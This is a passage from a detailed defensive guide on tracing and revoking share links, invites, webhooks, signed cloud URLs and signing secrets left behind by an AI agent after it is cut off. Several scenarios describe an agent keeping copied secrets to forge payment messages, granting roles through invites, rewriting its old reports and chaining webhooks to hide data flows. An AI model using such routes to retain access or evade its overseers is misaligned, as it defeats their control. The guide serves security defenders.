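The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft in May 2015. In August, Microsoft replied that sharing through short links "appears by design" and didn't warrant a security case. It removed the button in March 2016 and, around the same time, changed OneDrive so that one link no longer exposed the others. Microsoft told the researchers that their report had played no part in removing the button. Existing short links still worked when the paper appeared.

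Google responded faster to a related finding about Google Maps, whose short links had five-character tokens. Within six days of the report, new links had 11 or 12. A few extra characters make a large difference. If Bitly had used ten characters for the same number of links, an attacker would have needed about

62⁴ / 0.42 ≈ 35 million

guesses to find one working link, instead of two or three.

OneDrive has removed its link-shortening button, so the study's findings on short links are now mainly of historical interest, but an agent that uses a link shortener can recreate the problem. Georgiev and Shmatikov also found that Google Drive still allowed access to documents in the trash. Google may have changed this since, but anyone who deletes a file to disable its share link should also remove the link or delete the file permanently.

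Search engines can find links without guessing. Georgiev and Shmatikov describe an earlier case in which Google indexed links that Uber customers had used to share the progress of their rides. The links revealed the customers' exact addresses, and Uber responded by making them expire after 48 hours. In 2025, ChatGPT and Grok conversations that users had shared by link also appeared in search results. Grok users had only pressed the share button, while ChatGPT users had also ticked a box that made the shared conversation discoverable. OpenAI withdrew that option after the press reported what people could find.

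Google Drive has a comparable setting for open and organisation links, allowFileDiscovery, which determines whether people can find the file through search or need the link. An agent that shares files through Google's API can turn it on, so a review of the agent's links should cover this setting as well as the scope.

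## Invite links and webhooks

An invite lets whoever holds it become a member. Cancelling the invite doesn't remove people who have already joined, because their membership no longer depends on it. The owner has to cancel any invite that still works and remove every account that joined through one.

Slack and Discord invites normally work for anyone who has the link, while GitHub and Microsoft address each invitation to one person.

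| | Slack invite link | Discord invite | GitHub organisation invitation | Microsoft guest invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default life | 30 days | 7 days in the app, 24 hours through the API | 7 days | Apparently unlimited |
| Use limit | 400 people | None by default | One person | One person |
| If its creator's account goes | Probably works | Works, according to users | Not specified | Probably works |
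| Who can cancel it | Workspace owners and admins | People with permission to manage the channel or server | Organisation owners | Anyone who can delete the guest account |

### Slack

By default, any Slack member can invite others. According to Slack's *Invite new members to your workspace*, members who can send invitations can also create invite links on every plan except Enterprise. An agent that controls an employee's browser could therefore create a link without special permissions. Members don't have this option in workspaces that use single sign-on, where people log in through their employer's login system.

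Emailed invitations also last 30 days. If someone sends many and few people accept, Slack may stop them from sending more, and it suggests sharing an invite link instead. An agent that follows this advice creates a link that works for anyone, while the invitations it emailed to specific people remain valid.

Slack's *Manage pending invitations and invite links for your workspace* describes how an owner or admin can cancel both:

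1. Open Admin, then Workspace settings, People and Invitations.
2. On the "Invite links" tab, check who created each link and when, and click Deactivate next to the agent's links.
3. On the "Pending" tab, delete the agent's emailed invitations.

An admin can also renew an expired link, so a colleague could reactivate one of the agent's links by mistake. Tightknit's *Effective Slack Invite Link Management Tips for Community Managers* advises setting links to never expire, which conflicts with Slack's statement that they expire after 30 days. The never-expire option may have existed only at certain times or on certain plans, so an admin shouldn't assume that an old link has expired.

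Slack doesn't specify what happens to a link when someone deactivates its creator's account. The link is a record that the workspace's admins manage, so it probably keeps working.

### A link that three people used

Suppose an agent creates a Slack invite link on 1 June and sends it to a supplier. Three people join on 2 June. The company disables the agent's account on 3 June, but the link probably still works and has room for another 397 people. An admin deactivates the link on 4 June, so nobody else can join through it, but the three people who already joined remain members.

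Unlike a signed link, which ends at the first of several limits, access through an invite continues until the last part of it ends. If *T*(link) is when the invite stops working and *M*₁ to *M*ₙ are when someone removes each of the *n* people who joined, then

T(invite) = max(*T*(link), *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ).

In the example, *T*(link) is 4 June, but the three values of *M* are infinite until someone removes those people.

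The formula leaves out anyone the new members invite. If one of the three creates another invite link on 3 June, Slack lists it under that person's name, with nothing to connect it to the agent. The admin should deactivate the agent's link first, because otherwise someone could rejoin under another email address. The admin should then remove the three accounts and check for invites they created.

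### Discord

An invite created in Discord's app lasts seven days by default. Discord says that since June 2023, only Community Servers, which have turned on a set of extra features, can create invites that never expire. On other servers, an invite can last at most 30 days.

An agent is more likely to create invites through Discord's API. *CreateChannelInvite*, in the documentation for the third-party programming library Discordeno, lists the API's defaults as a 24-hour lifetime and unlimited uses. An agent that accepts these defaults creates a shorter-lived invite than an employee would in the app, but it can request one that never expires by setting the duration to zero.

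Creating a Discord invite requires less authority than listing or deleting one. According to Discord's *Channel Object*, a program needs the Create Instant Invite permission to create an invite and the Manage Channels permission to list a channel's invites. Deleting an invite requires permission to manage either the channel or the whole server. A clean-up script that runs with the agent's credentials may therefore fail to list or delete the invites the agent created. An administrator can do both under Server Settings > Invites, and can also pause all invites while investigating.

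Discord's *Invite Resource* describes an invite's record, which includes the creator, creation time and number of uses, but not the names of the people who joined. An administrator should copy the record before deleting the invite, because the number of uses shows how many joins to account for.

Two posts on Discord's support forum suggest that an invite can keep working after its creator is banned or their account is deleted. In *Auto-Delete Invite Links From Banned Members*, a user reports a few cases in which a banned member's link stayed open and people used it. In *Do server invites still last after the creator's account is deleted?*, another user replies that the invite should still work. Neither post is an official answer, but both are consistent with how recorded links usually work.

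A Discord invite can also assign roles, which determine what a member can see and do. According to Discord's *Using Community Invites*, members keep these roles after the invite expires or is deleted, and people already in the server can receive them too. An agent can therefore use an invite to give an existing member more access, as long as the role ranks below the agent's own highest role. Checking only for new members would miss this added access.

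Discord offers a temporary membership that ends when the person disconnects, unless they have a role. An invite that grants both temporary membership and a role would therefore presumably create a permanent member. Limiting the invite to a list of user IDs is safer because only those users can see or accept it, so having the link is no longer enough to join. The memberships and roles it grants still outlast the invite.

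#### Old codes that lead to another server

A Discord invite link can still cause harm after the invite is cancelled. Check Point Research's *From Trust to Threat* (2025) describes attackers who took over the codes of expired invites that other communities had published. They could do this because Discord lets a server with its highest level of paid upgrades choose a custom invite code. People who followed the old links arrived at the attackers' server, where a fake verification step tricked them into running malware.

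The risk depends on the invite code. Discord's temporary invites have random codes of seven or eight characters, which become available when the invites expire. If an administrator deletes a temporary invite early, its code becomes available immediately unless it contains a capital letter, in which case Discord reserves it until the original expiry time.

Permanent invites have ten-character codes, and nobody can reuse one that contains a capital letter. There are 62 possible characters, of which 36 are lowercase letters or digits, so the proportion without capitals is

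(36/62)¹⁰ ≈ 0.44%.

Check Point Research recommends permanent invites for this reason. That makes sense for a community that publishes its invite on a website, but a permanent invite from an agent works until someone finds and deletes it. For a link sent privately to one supplier, a short expiry is probably better, despite the small risk that someone later takes over the code. If the agent posted the invite publicly, the administrator should also remove or replace the posts. Discord may have changed these rules since June 2025.

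### GitHub

GitHub invitations are harder to misuse because each is for a particular person. According to GitHub's *Inviting users to join your organization*, only an organisation's owners can send them. If an owner invites someone by email, the recipient can accept only from an account where that email address is verified, so a stranger who finds the link in a log can't use it.

GitHub invitations to join an organization or work on a single repository expire after seven days if nobody accepts them (*Self-expiring repository and organization invitations*, 2020). An owner can retry an expired invitation, so an administrator should cancel expired invitations as well as pending ones.

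An agent with an owner's permissions can still create a lot of work in seven days. GitHub allows 500 organisation invitations in 24 hours if the organisation is more than a month old or on a paid plan, so up to

500 × 7 = 3,500

could be pending at once. The owner can also restore the old privileges of someone who was a member within the last three months. An agent could use this to give a former contractor back all their access with one invitation.

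An owner can cancel a pending invitation by opening the organisation's People page, selecting Invitations and clicking Cancel invitation next to the person's name, according to GitHub's *Canceling or editing an invitation to join your organization*. After the person accepts, the owner has to remove them as a member instead. GitHub doesn't say whether removing the owner who sent an invitation cancels it.

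### Microsoft guest accounts

A Microsoft guest is an outsider with an account in an organisation's Entra directory. To invite one, a program sends the person's email address to Microsoft and receives a redemption link. According to Microsoft's *invitation resource type*, Microsoft emails the link only if the program asks. An agent can therefore deliver the link itself, and its tool log will probably contain a copy.

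According to Microsoft's page on guest users' properties, the organisation gets the guest account when someone sends the invitation. The account then stays in the PendingAcceptance state until the guest accepts. Microsoft's page on the invitation process is less clear, because it places the account's creation after the guest accepts but also describes the user as "created as part of the invitation creation".

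Removing every copy of a guest invitation would not keep the guest out, because the account matters more than the redemption link. Microsoft's *B2B collaboration invitation redemption* explains that once the account exists, the guest can go straight to one of the organisation's apps and accept the invitation there. A stranger would find the link harder to use, because accepting the invitation requires signing in as the invited person.

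Microsoft's pages give no time limit for accepting a guest invitation. Durkan, who holds a Microsoft award for community experts, told Mukherjee (2023) on Microsoft's forum that the invitation doesn't expire (*What will happen if a guest user does not accept the invitation*). Another user told Kyrouz (2022) that an administrator can't delete the invitation itself, but can make it useless by deleting the pending guest account (*How can I administratively cancel guest invitations?*). This is consistent with Microsoft's list of operations, which includes creating an invitation but not listing or cancelling one.

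Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Purge Guest Accounts with Unredeemed Invitations from Entra ID* (2023) describes how to find and delete guest accounts that haven't redeemed their invitations, ideally through a regular scheduled job. After an incident, the administrator also has to check guests who accepted. By default, Entra records the inviter as the guest's sponsor, which helps identify guests the agent invited. But if the agent worked through an employee's account, the sponsor will be the employee.

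An agent with enough permissions can also transfer an existing guest's access to a different email address. Microsoft lets a program reset a guest's redemption status and send a new invitation to another address. The account keeps its ID, group memberships and apps. A search for new accounts would miss this change, so the administrator should also check old guest accounts for new email addresses.

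### Three things people call a webhook secret

An agent that connects one service to another can leave behind three different things, all of which people call a webhook secret:

| What remains | What it is for | What someone can do with it | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming webhook address | Accepting messages from a program | Post messages | Delete the webhook |
| Outgoing subscription | Sending news of events to a registered address | Receive the data, if they control that address | Delete the subscription |
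| Signing secret | Letting the receiver check who sent a message | Forge messages that the receiver accepts | Replace the secret and make the receiver reject the old one |

Revoking the agent's token often leaves all three in place. The table below gives the likely results for Slack, Discord, GitHub and Stripe. Most are inferences from who owns each record, so an owner should test them before relying on them.

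| What the agent created | Creating user leaves | App is uninstalled | Agent's token is revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack incoming address | Unclear, because the app may stay installed | Stops | Probably works while the app stays installed |
| Discord incoming address | Probably works | Unclear | Works |
| GitHub subscription on a repository | Probably works | Probably works | Probably works |
| Stripe subscription on a company's account | Probably works | Probably works | Probably works |

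Uninstalling a Slack app or GitHub App should stop the events it receives through its installation. But if the app used its access to add a separate event subscription to a repository, that subscription belongs to the repository and will probably remain.

None of these events changes a signing secret that the agent has already copied. If the event ends the subscription, the service stops sending genuine messages, but the receiver may still accept forged ones.

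### Incoming webhook addresses

According to Discord's *Webhook Resource*, an incoming webhook's URL contains the webhook's ID and a long token, and anyone who has the URL can post to it without another credential. The sender can choose the name and picture that appear with each message, so a stranger with the URL could pose as the company's IT department.

Anyone with a Discord webhook's URL can fetch, edit or delete any message the webhook sent, if they have the message's ID. Discord returns that ID when a program asks it to confirm that a message has gone through. An agent that saved the IDs could rewrite its old reports after losing its account. An administrator should copy those messages before doing anything that might alert the agent, then delete the webhook.

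Anyone with Discord's Manage Webhooks permission can list a server's webhooks, see who created each one and delete any of them. Someone who has only a webhook's address can also delete it by sending a DELETE request to that address. An employee who finds the address in an agent's transcript can therefore shut off the webhook without waiting for an administrator, but an attacker who has the address can also stop any security alerts the company sends through it.

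Slack's incoming webhook URLs are more limited. Each belongs to an installed app and posts to one channel, and the holder can't use it to edit or delete earlier messages. GitHub and Stripe have no equivalent for posting content, so an agent needs a token or API key to write to them, and revoking that credential ends its access.

### Outgoing subscriptions

An outgoing subscription keeps sending new data, including information that didn't exist when the agent created it, and the recipient doesn't have to request it. A forgotten download link usually exposes only one file, though a link to a shared folder can also expose files added later.

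Suppose an agent adds a subscription to a private GitHub repository so that a supplier hears about code changes. The company shuts the agent down, but nobody deletes the subscription. If the repository produces 40 events a day, the supplier receives

40 × 90 = 3,600

messages over the next 90 days. A message about new code includes the authors' email addresses, their descriptions of the changes and the names of the changed files, though not the files' contents. On Stripe, the messages could include customers' names and payments.

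The company can't inspect or delete what the supplier's server has already received. If the supplier later gives up its web domain, whoever registers it next can start receiving the messages. This resembles the reuse of Discord invite codes, but the new owner of the domain doesn't need anyone to click a link.

An agent can also connect two webhooks so that neither service shows the whole path. Discord accepts GitHub's event messages at an incoming webhook's address if "/github" is added to the end. An agent could create the incoming webhook on an outsider's Discord server and register that address with the company's GitHub repository, which would then send events there. The company can't manage webhooks on the outsider's server, so it has to delete the webhook on GitHub. If it finds the full address there, it could also delete the Discord webhook by sending a DELETE request.

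A Discord channel follower is a subscription that copies announcements from one channel into another. An agent needs permission to manage webhooks only in the receiving channel. According to Discord's reference, some details disappear from a follower's record if its creator loses access to the source server. This implies that the record itself remains, though Discord doesn't specify whether the follower keeps copying new messages.

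To end a webhook subscription, an administrator deletes its entry in the webhook settings of the repository, organisation or payment account. GitHub lists repository and organisation webhooks separately, so an administrator has to check both. If the signing secret is changed but the entry remains, the recipient still gets the messages and can read them, but can no longer check their signatures.

### How a receiver checks a signature

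A receiver's address is often easy to find, so anyone can send it a false message. To prevent this, the sending service signs each message with a secret that it shares with the receiver. Slack, GitHub and Stripe use HMAC-SHA256, the same keyed hash that Amazon and Azure use for their signed links. The receiver checks a message in five steps:

1. It reads the body exactly as it arrived, before any other software reformats it. Even one extra space changes the signature.
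2. It reads the signature from the message's headers, along with the timestamp if there is one.
3. It builds the string that the sender signed. Stripe joins the timestamp and the body with a full stop, Slack uses "v0:", the timestamp, a colon and the body, and GitHub uses the body alone.
4. It computes HMAC-SHA256(secret, string) and compares the result with the signature. The comparison should take the same time wherever the first difference is, because an ordinary comparison stops there and can reveal how many characters an attacker has guessed correctly.
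5. If there is a timestamp, it rejects messages that are too old. Five minutes is a common limit.

For example, if the secret is "It's a Secret to Everybody" and the body is "Hello, World!", GitHub's signature begins with 757107ea. Changing the exclamation mark to a full stop would produce an unrelated signature.

The timestamp limits how long someone can reuse an intercepted message. The signature covers the timestamp, so they can't replace it with a newer one. GitHub's signature has no timestamp, so a receiver can block repeats only by storing the signatures it has already accepted.

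With HMAC, anyone who can check messages can also forge them. Suppose an agent sets up the program that receives Stripe's payment messages for an online shop and keeps a copy of the secret. After the shop revokes the agent's access, the agent or anyone who reads its logs can still send the program a message reporting a payment that never happened. The message will pass all five checks, and the shop may ship the goods.

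Discord avoids this problem for the events it sends to apps. It signs them with a private key that it never shares, so the receiver holds only a public key, which can't be used to forge messages.

### Replacing a signing secret without losing messages

If the sender and receiver change secrets at different times, the receiver rejects genuine messages in between. As with content-delivery keys, an overlap avoids this: the receiver first accepts signatures made with either secret, and the sender then switches to the new one. The receiver can drop the old secret once all messages signed with it have arrived, including any that the sender is retrying.

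Each GitHub webhook subscription has only one secret at a time, so the receiver has to accept both the old and new secrets during a change. Stripe can instead sign each message with both secrets for up to 24 hours, which lets the receiver switch to the new one at any point in that period without losing messages.

After an incident, the agent must not have access to the new secret, and the overlap when both secrets work should last minutes instead of a day. If a forged message could move money or deploy code, it's safer to remove the old secret immediately and recover the rejected messages afterwards.

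How easily a receiver can recover missed messages depends on the sender. Stripe retries failed messages for up to three days, so a receiver that rejects messages for ten minutes should eventually get everything. Slack retries only three times, the last about five minutes after the previous attempt, so some events could be lost. GitHub doesn't retry automatically, but an administrator can ask it to resend messages from the last three days.

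## Finding what the agent issued

An administrator can usually list recorded links but not signed ones, because an agent can create a signed link without contacting the storage service. In his Amazon tests, de Jager found that S3's own logs and CloudTrail recorded the use of a presigned URL but not its creation. Sivakumaran reported the same gap for SAS links on Azure.

Some signing methods leave a trace. *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and Shiva P, 2025) shows that Azure's storage logs record each request for a user delegation key as GetUserDelegationKey, along with the requester's name. The entry shows only that the agent was able to sign links, not how many it made.

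Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging* lists signBlob, which signs with a Google-managed key, among the operations that Data Access logs can record. An administrator who has enabled those logs can count the calls, but the entries probably don't identify the shared files, because the agent sends Google only a hash of each request. Both the Azure and Google logs are off by default.

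The search therefore starts with the agent's own record, then moves to the services' lists and the logs of use.

### The agent's own record

This record includes the agent's tool calls and their outputs, the messages it sent and the files it wrote. Tool outputs are the best place to start, because a tool that creates a link normally returns it. The files are also worth searching, because an agent that writes code could leave links in them. The security company JUMPSEC describes a web application that loaded a JavaScript file containing SAS tokens.

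| Type of link | Text to search for | What a match reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon presigned URL, Version 4 | X-Amz-Signature, X-Amz-Credential | Key ID, start time and stated life |
| Amazon presigned URL, Version 2 | AWSAccessKeyId with Signature and Expires | Key ID and expiry |
| Any Azure SAS | sig and sv, near core.windows.net | Expiry and permissions, unless a stored policy sets them |
| Azure user delegation SAS | skoid | The identity that requested the key |
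| Azure account SAS | ss and srt | The services and resource types it covers |
| Google signed URL | X-Goog-Signature, X-Goog-Credential | The signing account or HMAC key |
| Content-delivery link | KeyName or Key-Pair-Id | The key that signed it |
| Share link, invite or webhook | The service's host name | The record to look up |

It's best to search for parameter names without the equals sign, because the sign may have become "%3D" if the agent put one link inside another. Short names such as "sig" produce many false matches, so the Azure search should also include the host name.

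The investigator should search for signing commands as well as finished links. These commands include generate_presigned_url in Amazon's Python library, generate_blob_sas in Azure's, and sign-url in Google's command-line tool. If an agent runs a script that signs 500 URLs, emails them to a supplier and prints only "done", the transcript will contain the script but none of the URLs. The investigator may be able to work out which files the script covered by comparing it with a list of the folder's contents at the time, and the sent email may contain the links.

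Redacting logs can also hide links. AWS's *Logging interactions and mitigations* advises programs that log URLs to mask the signature or the whole query string, or to treat the log as highly confidential. Masking only the signature is better for an investigation because it leaves the file's path, the key ID and the expiry. Without the query string, a request made with a presigned URL looks like any other request for the file.

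The agent may have issued links or secrets even if a search of its transcript finds none, because the transcript may omit the output of long commands or work that the agent passed to another program. A log kept by the tool server is a useful second source, because the agent can't leave things out of it unless it can edit that server's files.

### Lists and audit events

The administrator can look for recorded links in each service's list of shares, invites and webhooks. On Slack and Discord, they can look for invites created by the agent's account. On Google Drive, where permissions don't show who created them, they have to compare the shared files with the agent's tool calls.

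These lists show only what exists now. If an agent created an invite, three people used it to join, and the agent then deleted it, the invite would not appear in the list. An audit log that records creation and deletion would still show it, if the service keeps one and the company's plan includes it.

If the agent worked through an employee's account, audit events are recorded under the employee's name. Suppose the log shows that Maria's account opened 14 files to anyone with the link last week. Five of those events happened while her agent was running, and its transcript contains matching tool calls for four. The administrator should ask Maria about the fifth and disable the link if she doesn't recognise it.

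An agent can also expose files by changing the storage service's access settings, and cloud providers record most such changes by default. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail keeps the last 90 days of bucket-level calls, including bucket policy changes. Azure's activity log records changes to roles and to a storage account's settings. Azed and colleagues provide queries that find new role assignments and storage accounts opened to anonymous access.

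Google's always-on log records changes to a bucket's access policy or to an individual object's access list. It doesn't record access lists set when the object is created, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. If an agent uploads a file and makes it public in the same request, the administrator won't find an entry for that in this log and has to check the permissions on the objects themselves.

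### Evidence of use on Amazon

S3 can record the use of a presigned URL in CloudTrail data events, which cover operations on individual objects, and in server access logs, which list requests to a bucket. Both are off by default.

De Jager's article includes a server access log line from a test on 7 March 2023. These are its most useful fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17:49:10 UTC | When S3 received the request |
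| Remote IP | 60.95.35.155 | The apparent address of whoever used the link |
| Operation and key | REST.GET.OBJECT, payload.txt | Someone downloaded this file |
| Status | 200 | The download succeeded |
| Authentication type | QueryString | The signature was in the URL |
| X-Amz-Date | 20230307T174602Z | The URL's start time was 17:46:02 |
| X-Amz-Expires | 21599 | Its stated life was one second short of six hours |
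| X-Amz-Credential | ASIA…/20230307/eu-west-1/s3/aws4_request | The signer used a temporary credential |

The combination of QueryString and X-Amz-Expires shows that the request used a presigned URL. Someone used the URL 3 minutes and 8 seconds after its start time, which may differ from the time it was signed. Its stated expiry was 23:46:01.

De Jager masked most of the key ID for publication, but a real log shows the full ID, which ties the request to one credential. If the same ID appears in CloudTrail's record of the agent's role session, or in a URL in the agent's transcript, that session signed the link. The log's requester field is less dependable. It gives the role and session name in a 2013 entry that AWS decoded, but only an account ID in de Jager's line.

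Each CloudTrail data event records both the key ID and the identity. In de Jager's example, the user personal_research signed a URL with a long-term key at 16:14:48, and someone used it at 16:48:09.

#### The denied request for an icon

De Jager's log has another line from the same second, showing a 403 AccessDenied for favicon.ico, the small icon that browsers display beside a page's title. The browser requested the icon automatically after opening the presigned URL. The URL's signature covered only payload.txt, so the icon request was unauthenticated and S3 refused it. An investigator who saw only this line might wrongly conclude that S3 had blocked the presigned URL.

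The investigator should therefore check the file's name before the status. The icon request also suggests that someone opened the link in a browser, since download programs don't usually request icons.

#### Searching the whole log

AWS's *Identifying presigned requests* provides queries for both kinds of log. They select requests with the QueryString type and an X-Amz-Expires parameter. They miss Version 2 URLs, which use an Expires parameter instead, so the investigator should also search for QueryString requests with signature version SigV2. Presigned upload forms have their own type, HtmlForm.

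The results will include employees' ordinary downloads, because the S3 console also uses presigned URLs. Grouping the requests by requester separates those downloads from requests that used links signed by the agent's role. Grouping by network address may show whether one recipient used several of the agent's links, although many people behind a company's proxy can share one address.

An unused link doesn't appear in either log. A link missing from the server access log may still have been used, because AWS delivers those logs on a best-effort basis, usually within a few hours.

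### Evidence of use on Azure and Google Cloud

Azure records the use of SAS links in its storage logs if an administrator has turned on logging. Links signed with an account key have the authentication type SAS, while user delegation links have DelegationSas, so a search for only the SAS type misses user delegation links. Some SAS entries don't come from shared links. Azed and colleagues found that Microsoft's Storage Explorer can list files with an account key and then switch to a SAS for uploads and downloads.

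To help connect a user delegation link to the agent, the administrator can take the delegator's object ID from the link's skoid parameter, look it up in Entra, and compare it with the requester of each GetUserDelegationKey entry. Agents that share an identity also share this ID.

The correlation ID, in the scid parameter, can distinguish between individual links. According to Microsoft, the program that creates a link can put the same random ID in the link and in its own audit log. When someone uses the link, an investigator can match the storage log entry to the program's record of creating it. The ID is optional, so it helps only if whoever set up the agent's signing tool planned for it.

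Without a correlation ID, an investigator who has found a link can look for its signature's hash. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* explains the process:

1. Copy the value of the link's sig parameter and undo the URL encoding, so that "%2B" becomes "+" again.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the result.
3. Search for that hash in the AuthenticationHash field of the storage logs.

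In *Unable to replicate the SasSignature SHA256 in Azure Blob diagnostic audit logs*, Hauer at first couldn't reproduce the logged SHA-256 hashes of SAS signatures. Hashing the signature's Base64 text without first decoding it into bytes solved the problem. If the hash matches, every log entry with that hash records a request that used the same signature, even if the requests came from different network addresses.

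The logs can also show which of the storage account's two keys signed a link, which the link itself doesn't show. The hash field for a SAS begins with "key1" or "key2", according to Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference*. Even if every known link used key1, an unused link could depend on key2. Replacing both keys is therefore safer unless the administrator knows that the agent never had key2.

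Azure also counts transactions automatically, by authentication type, including SAS and DelegationSas. An owner who never turned on logging can therefore still check whether anyone used a SAS at a particular time, but not which file they opened. Google Cloud has a similar count of signed requests, grouped by signing method and access ID, according to *GCP Cloud Storage Metrics*, a reference page from the monitoring company Observe.

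An owner can record individual requests on Google Cloud by enabling Data Access logs or usage logs. Data Access logs arrive within seconds, but they don't cover access to public objects, and they omit the user's email and network address for some browser downloads. Usage logs cover public objects. According to Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs*, they arrive hourly and contain the full URL, including every query parameter.

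A signer can label Google links in advance, as with Azure's correlation ID. Google copies up to four custom values from a request into its audit log, and the signer can put these values in the URL. AWS describes a similar method of adding a custom parameter to a presigned URL and then searching for it in the server access log.

### Putting a limit on what nobody can list

The owner may find some links by searching but can't know how many others exist. The owner can still calculate how much the others could expose, using the permissions the agent had and the longest time its credentials allowed a link to work.

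For each identity *i* that the agent could sign as, let *N*ᵢ be the number of files that identity could read, and *D*ᵢ the longest time after the agent's cut-off that a link could keep working. The upper bound, in file-hours, is

B = *N*₁*D*₁ + *N*₂*D*₂ + … + *N*ₙ*D*ₙ.

Suppose a company cuts off an agent at 15:00 on a Monday. The agent could assume two Amazon roles. Sessions could last up to an hour in the role for drawings and up to 12 hours in the role for reports. The agent could also request seven-day Azure delegation keys for a store of contracts. It had no long-term keys.

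If the owner has no record of when the agent obtained these credentials, the safe assumption is that it renewed all of them just before 15:00. Logs can replace that assumption with actual times. Suppose they show that the last session for drawings began at 14:30 on Monday, the last one for reports began at 06:00, and the agent last requested a delegation key at 09:00 the previous Thursday. The final two columns use those times and assume that each credential had its maximum life:

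| Files | Number | Longest life without logs | File-hours without logs | Longest life with logs | File-hours with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 1,200 | 1 hour | 1,200 | 30 minutes | 600 |
| Reports | 5,000 | 12 hours | 60,000 | 3 hours | 15,000 |
| Contracts | 300 | 168 hours | 50,400 | 66 hours | 19,800 |
| Total | 6,500 | | 111,600 | | 35,400 |

The logs reduce the bound by about two-thirds and change the order of priority. The largest exposure turns out to be the contracts rather than the reports, even though there are far fewer contracts.

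The bound shows which files might still be exposed and for how long. It doesn't measure harm, because one contract may matter more than a thousand drawings. The owner should make a separate list of files that the agent could overwrite or delete, since a link can allow those operations too.

The number of files can also grow. A SAS for a whole container covers files added later, and an agent can sign an Amazon URL for a file that doesn't exist yet if it can predict the file's name. If employees add 20 contracts before Thursday morning, the owner should count 320. The owner should also recalculate if anyone gives one of the roles more permissions before its links expire.

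The calculation gives no limit on how long the links could work if the agent had an Azure account key, a content-delivery key or an Amazon user key. The owner then has to disable or replace the key instead of waiting for the links to expire.

This bound covers only the period after the cut-off. To find out what recipients may already have downloaded, the owner needs usage logs. Without them, the owner has to assume that someone could have downloaded any file the agent was able to share.

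### What logging costs and what it recovers

CloudTrail charges extra for data events, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. The wiki sysdesign-wiki cites a September 2025 post by Yelp for a price of $1 per million events. Yelp warned that data events could cost orders of magnitude more than server access logs. At that price, logging a bucket that gets 20 million requests a month would cost $20 a month, and a company with 10 billion monthly requests across all its buckets would pay $10,000.

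A company can use CloudTrail's selectors to log data events only for the operations and resources that matter, such as the buckets an agent can read. Server access logs cost less, but AWS warns that they omit details of how someone assumed a role, and the company may need those details to trace a link to the agent.

Azure's Log Analytics service charges for the data it takes in and keeps. Microsoft suggests that owners who rarely search their logs could save money by exporting them to ordinary storage and querying them there. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* also warns that Data Access logs can be large and incur extra charges. Google's usage logs cost the same to store as other files, and an owner can turn them on for a single bucket.

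Logging seems worth the money for confidential files that an agent can share. If someone used the agent's links to download three of the 1,200 drawings before the cut-off, the company could use reliable logs to identify those three and the addresses that received them. Without logs, it may have to treat all 1,200 as exposed. Detailed logs are less worth paying for on public website images, which attract many requests and aren't secret.

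If logging was off while the agent was working, turning it on later won't recover those requests. It's still worth doing straight away, because some links may work for several more days and the logs will show anyone who uses them.

### Working links inside the logs

A log that helps an investigator find a link can also expose it to other people who read the log. S3's server access logs and CloudTrail mask the signature in the requested URL, according to AWS, and Azure's storage logs replace it with a hash. Other programs may log the signature intact. For example, some companies run a proxy that decrypts employees' web traffic and logs the addresses they visit. If the proxy records full addresses, anyone who can read its log can use the links until they expire.

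De Jager's log shows that masking one field may not be enough. The signature is masked in the line for payload.txt, but when the browser requested the icon, it sent the full presigned URL in the Referer header, which S3 recorded with the signature intact. De Jager removed the session token before publishing the log, but the original presumably contained it. If so, anyone with access to that log could have copied a complete link. If S3 delivered the log three hours after the request, the link would still have had almost three hours left.

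Google's usage logs may be riskier, because they include every query parameter and Google doesn't mention masking the signature. If someone uses a seven-day signed URL soon after the agent creates it, a person who can read the log bucket could have a working link for almost the whole week, since the hourly log usually arrives about 15 minutes after the hour ends. That bucket needs access controls at least as strict as those on the files its logs cover, and the agent shouldn't be able to read it.

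AWS provides a search pattern for finding or masking signatures, which matches "X-Amz-Signature=" followed by 64 hexadecimal digits. An administrator can run it on agent transcripts and old logs, and should include the logs' Referer field. They should copy any evidence to a restricted place before masking it, because the hash that appears in Azure's storage logs can't be computed from a masked signature.

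The investigator's notes can leak links too. A spreadsheet of every link the agent created is a set of working credentials until someone disables the links. For signed links, the investigator can record the file, key ID, expiry and a hash of the signature, and keep the signature itself out of emails and support tickets.

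## Cutting the links off and proving it

Once an administrator knows which links an agent left, the usual order of work has four steps:

1. Stop the agent from issuing more. This means stopping its process, revoking its sign-in tokens and removing its permissions to assume roles, obtain signing keys and share files.
2. End the credentials that signed its links.
3. Delete the recorded links, such as document shares and invites.
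4. Remove the people who joined through invites, and delete webhook subscriptions.

Signing credentials come before recorded links because one change can end hundreds of signed links, including those nobody has found, while the administrator has to find and close each recorded link separately. Invites come before memberships because someone can rejoin through an invite that still works. Subscriptions don't depend on the other steps, so if one is sending out customer data, a second person should delete it at the start.

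The order should change if someone is using a link that can write or delete, because they may do new damage every minute, whereas a recipient who has already downloaded a file gains little from another hour of access. Suppose a recipient has upload URLs for hundreds of files on Amazon S3 and is replacing ten files a minute. The first two steps take the administrator 20 minutes, and adding a bucket rule that denies uploads by the agent's role takes two. Adding the rule last lets the recipient replace (20 + 2) × 10 = 220 files. Adding it first limits that to 20 files but leaves the agent's other links open for two more minutes.

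The emergency rule should deny the whole operation rather than one link, because the agent may still be issuing others. The files' modification times are the quickest sign of unwanted writes, since S3's access logs usually take a few hours to arrive. If the writes can only be stopped by replacing an Azure account key, the choice is harder, because that also interrupts every other program that uses the key.

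### Triage table

Moving a file can disable a download link to it and often disrupts less than the revocations below, but the link may work again if someone reuses the old name. The entry for content delivery networks also applies to Cloudflare's video service, where deleting a signing key revokes every URL signed with it, according to Cloudflare's *Delete signing keys*.

| Link or secret | What ends it automatically | Longest it can otherwise last | Narrowest revocation | What else that breaks |
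|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon URL signed by a role session | The URL's or the session's expiry | 12 hours, or 36 with some other temporary credentials | Deny that session by name or source identity | The session's other work |
| Amazon URL signed with a user's long-term key | The URL's expiry | 7 days from a start date that can be in the future; no stated limit for Version 2 | Deny that user one operation on one file | The user's other programs that need the file |
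| URL that an Amazon service signed with its own credentials | The URL's expiry | 1 hour in the known cases | None | Nothing |
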